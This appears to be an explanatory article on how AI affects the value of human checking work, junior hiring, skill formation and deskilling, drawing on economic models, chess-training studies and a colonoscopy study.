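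Having more work to check may not raise demand for checkers much. When checking is expensive, an employer can check less or buy a substitute instead of hiring more checkers. The company that He and colleagues studied, for example, turned to AI reviews.

Experts may also weaken their own position, because their corrections can become training data that makes the task cheaper to automate. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Experts might do better if they all withheld their corrections, but any one who refuses will lose the fee to someone with similar knowledge. High wages for checking could therefore be temporary, especially where corrections are easy to record and many people can supply them.

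Most of the evidence about employment is on younger workers. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's view that "the ladder is breaking" and an estimate that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. The estimate comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who compared workers aged 22 to 25 with others. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where people mainly use it to support their own judgement.

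In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

Remote work could also explain reduced junior hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI, even if AI had no effect. Many of these are desk jobs that people can do from home, where a novice can't easily overhear a colleague or ask a quick question. An employer with a remote team may therefore prefer people who already know the job. The 2025 version of the Stanford study reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. A stronger test would compare equally exposed jobs at firms that stayed in the office and firms that didn't.

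Whatever the cause, these figures don't show that checking has become more valuable. An employer might hire fewer juniors because AI does their tasks well enough without extra review by senior staff. Catalini and colleagues also cite 2024 research that found less demand for freelance writing and coding. That finding fits the claim that producing work has become cheaper, but it doesn't show whether clients spent the savings on editors and reviewers.

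### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

Catalini and colleagues also model the worry that junior staff who never do routine work won't learn to check it, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the simplified model, a checker's experience changes each year by

practice on real work + practice on simulated work − *dS*

where *d* is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, *S* equals total practice divided by *d*. Suppose people spend 60% of their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience a year. *S* then settles at 6. If automation halves the routine work, *S* eventually falls to 3 and every check costs twice as much. The decline is slow, though. After seven years, *S* would still be about 4.5 and checks would cost a third more than at the start, so a firm might not notice the problem until many of its experienced staff had left.

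The equation leaves out the experience people gain from checking. A junior who reviews 50 AI drafts a week, and later finds out which failed, may see more kinds of mistakes than one who writes a single draft. But people who read finished answers may learn less than those who struggle to produce them. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2019 study of robotic surgery by Matthew Beane, in which trainees who got too little practice through official training had to find other ways to learn.

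Learning can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working beside an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. Suppose a leading lawyer works with eight juniors. Automation cuts the number she needs to four, and the other four find jobs with weaker lawyers. All eight still have jobs, but only half as many learn from her, so there will be fewer excellent lawyers to teach the next generation.

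The displaced juniors might want to pay for a place with the best lawyer, since what they learn would raise their later earnings. In Ide's model they can't, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful.

AI could also increase the number of juniors who learn from the lawyer. If it halved the time she spends supervising each case, she could take twice as many cases with four juniors on each, which would bring her back to eight juniors. If it saved more time, she would train more than eight. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better than this gain in scale, but there is little data on where the displaced juniors go. Press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

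### Learning with a machine

Chess offers some evidence on whether machines can replace scarce teachers. *Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka, examines how being able to buy a chess computer to practise against affected players. It uses 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe from 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without access.

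Western European players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. The end of the Cold War changed much else for Soviet players, but two findings suggest that chess computers contributed to these shifts. Early machines were better training opponents for someone playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. The gains were also limited to players weaker than the computers available at the time.

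Players with few chess events nearby, who presumably had trouble finding good human opponents, gained the most. This supports Catalini and colleagues' hope that practice with AI could replace some of the experience juniors no longer get at work.

However, the computers were an imperfect replacement because they don't make sudden blunders, as people do when they lose concentration. Players with access to chess computers became worse at exploiting a human opponent's blunders, apparently because they had seen fewer of them in practice. Noticing a blunder is a form of checking, so a trainee who practises only with a very reliable AI might likewise get little practice at spotting errors, unless someone adds some on purpose.

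How much help a learner can ask for matters too. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the website of a 12-week experiment, describes how more than 200 chess-club students trained on the same app. For every student, the app pointed out positions with a best move to find and gave feedback afterwards. The researchers randomly gave some students a button that also showed them the best move whenever they wanted it.

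Students without the help button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. Those with the button used it more often as the weeks went on, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much. They lost the most learning on positions that were difficult but within their reach, where working out the move would have taught them most.

Students with the button also played fewer training games, so their smaller gain may come partly from less practice rather than from seeing the answers. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment doesn't compare training with AI to training without it. The students were also learning to find good moves themselves, which is not quite the same as learning to judge a machine's moves. Still, an employer who wants juniors to become competent reviewers has some reason to make them attempt a task before they see the AI's answer.

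### Losing a skill after years of practice

People who already have a skill may lose it if a machine does part of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. Doctors used it in some examinations and not in others.

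The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A plausible explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the fall could reflect a change in attention that a reminder would reverse. To find out whether the decline lasts, researchers could randomly give some doctors the AI,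 then test all of them without it several times over the following year.

If the effect is real, it matters even in hospitals where the AI is always on. Doctors still have to search the image unaided for growths that the AI has missed, and this ability appears to have declined.
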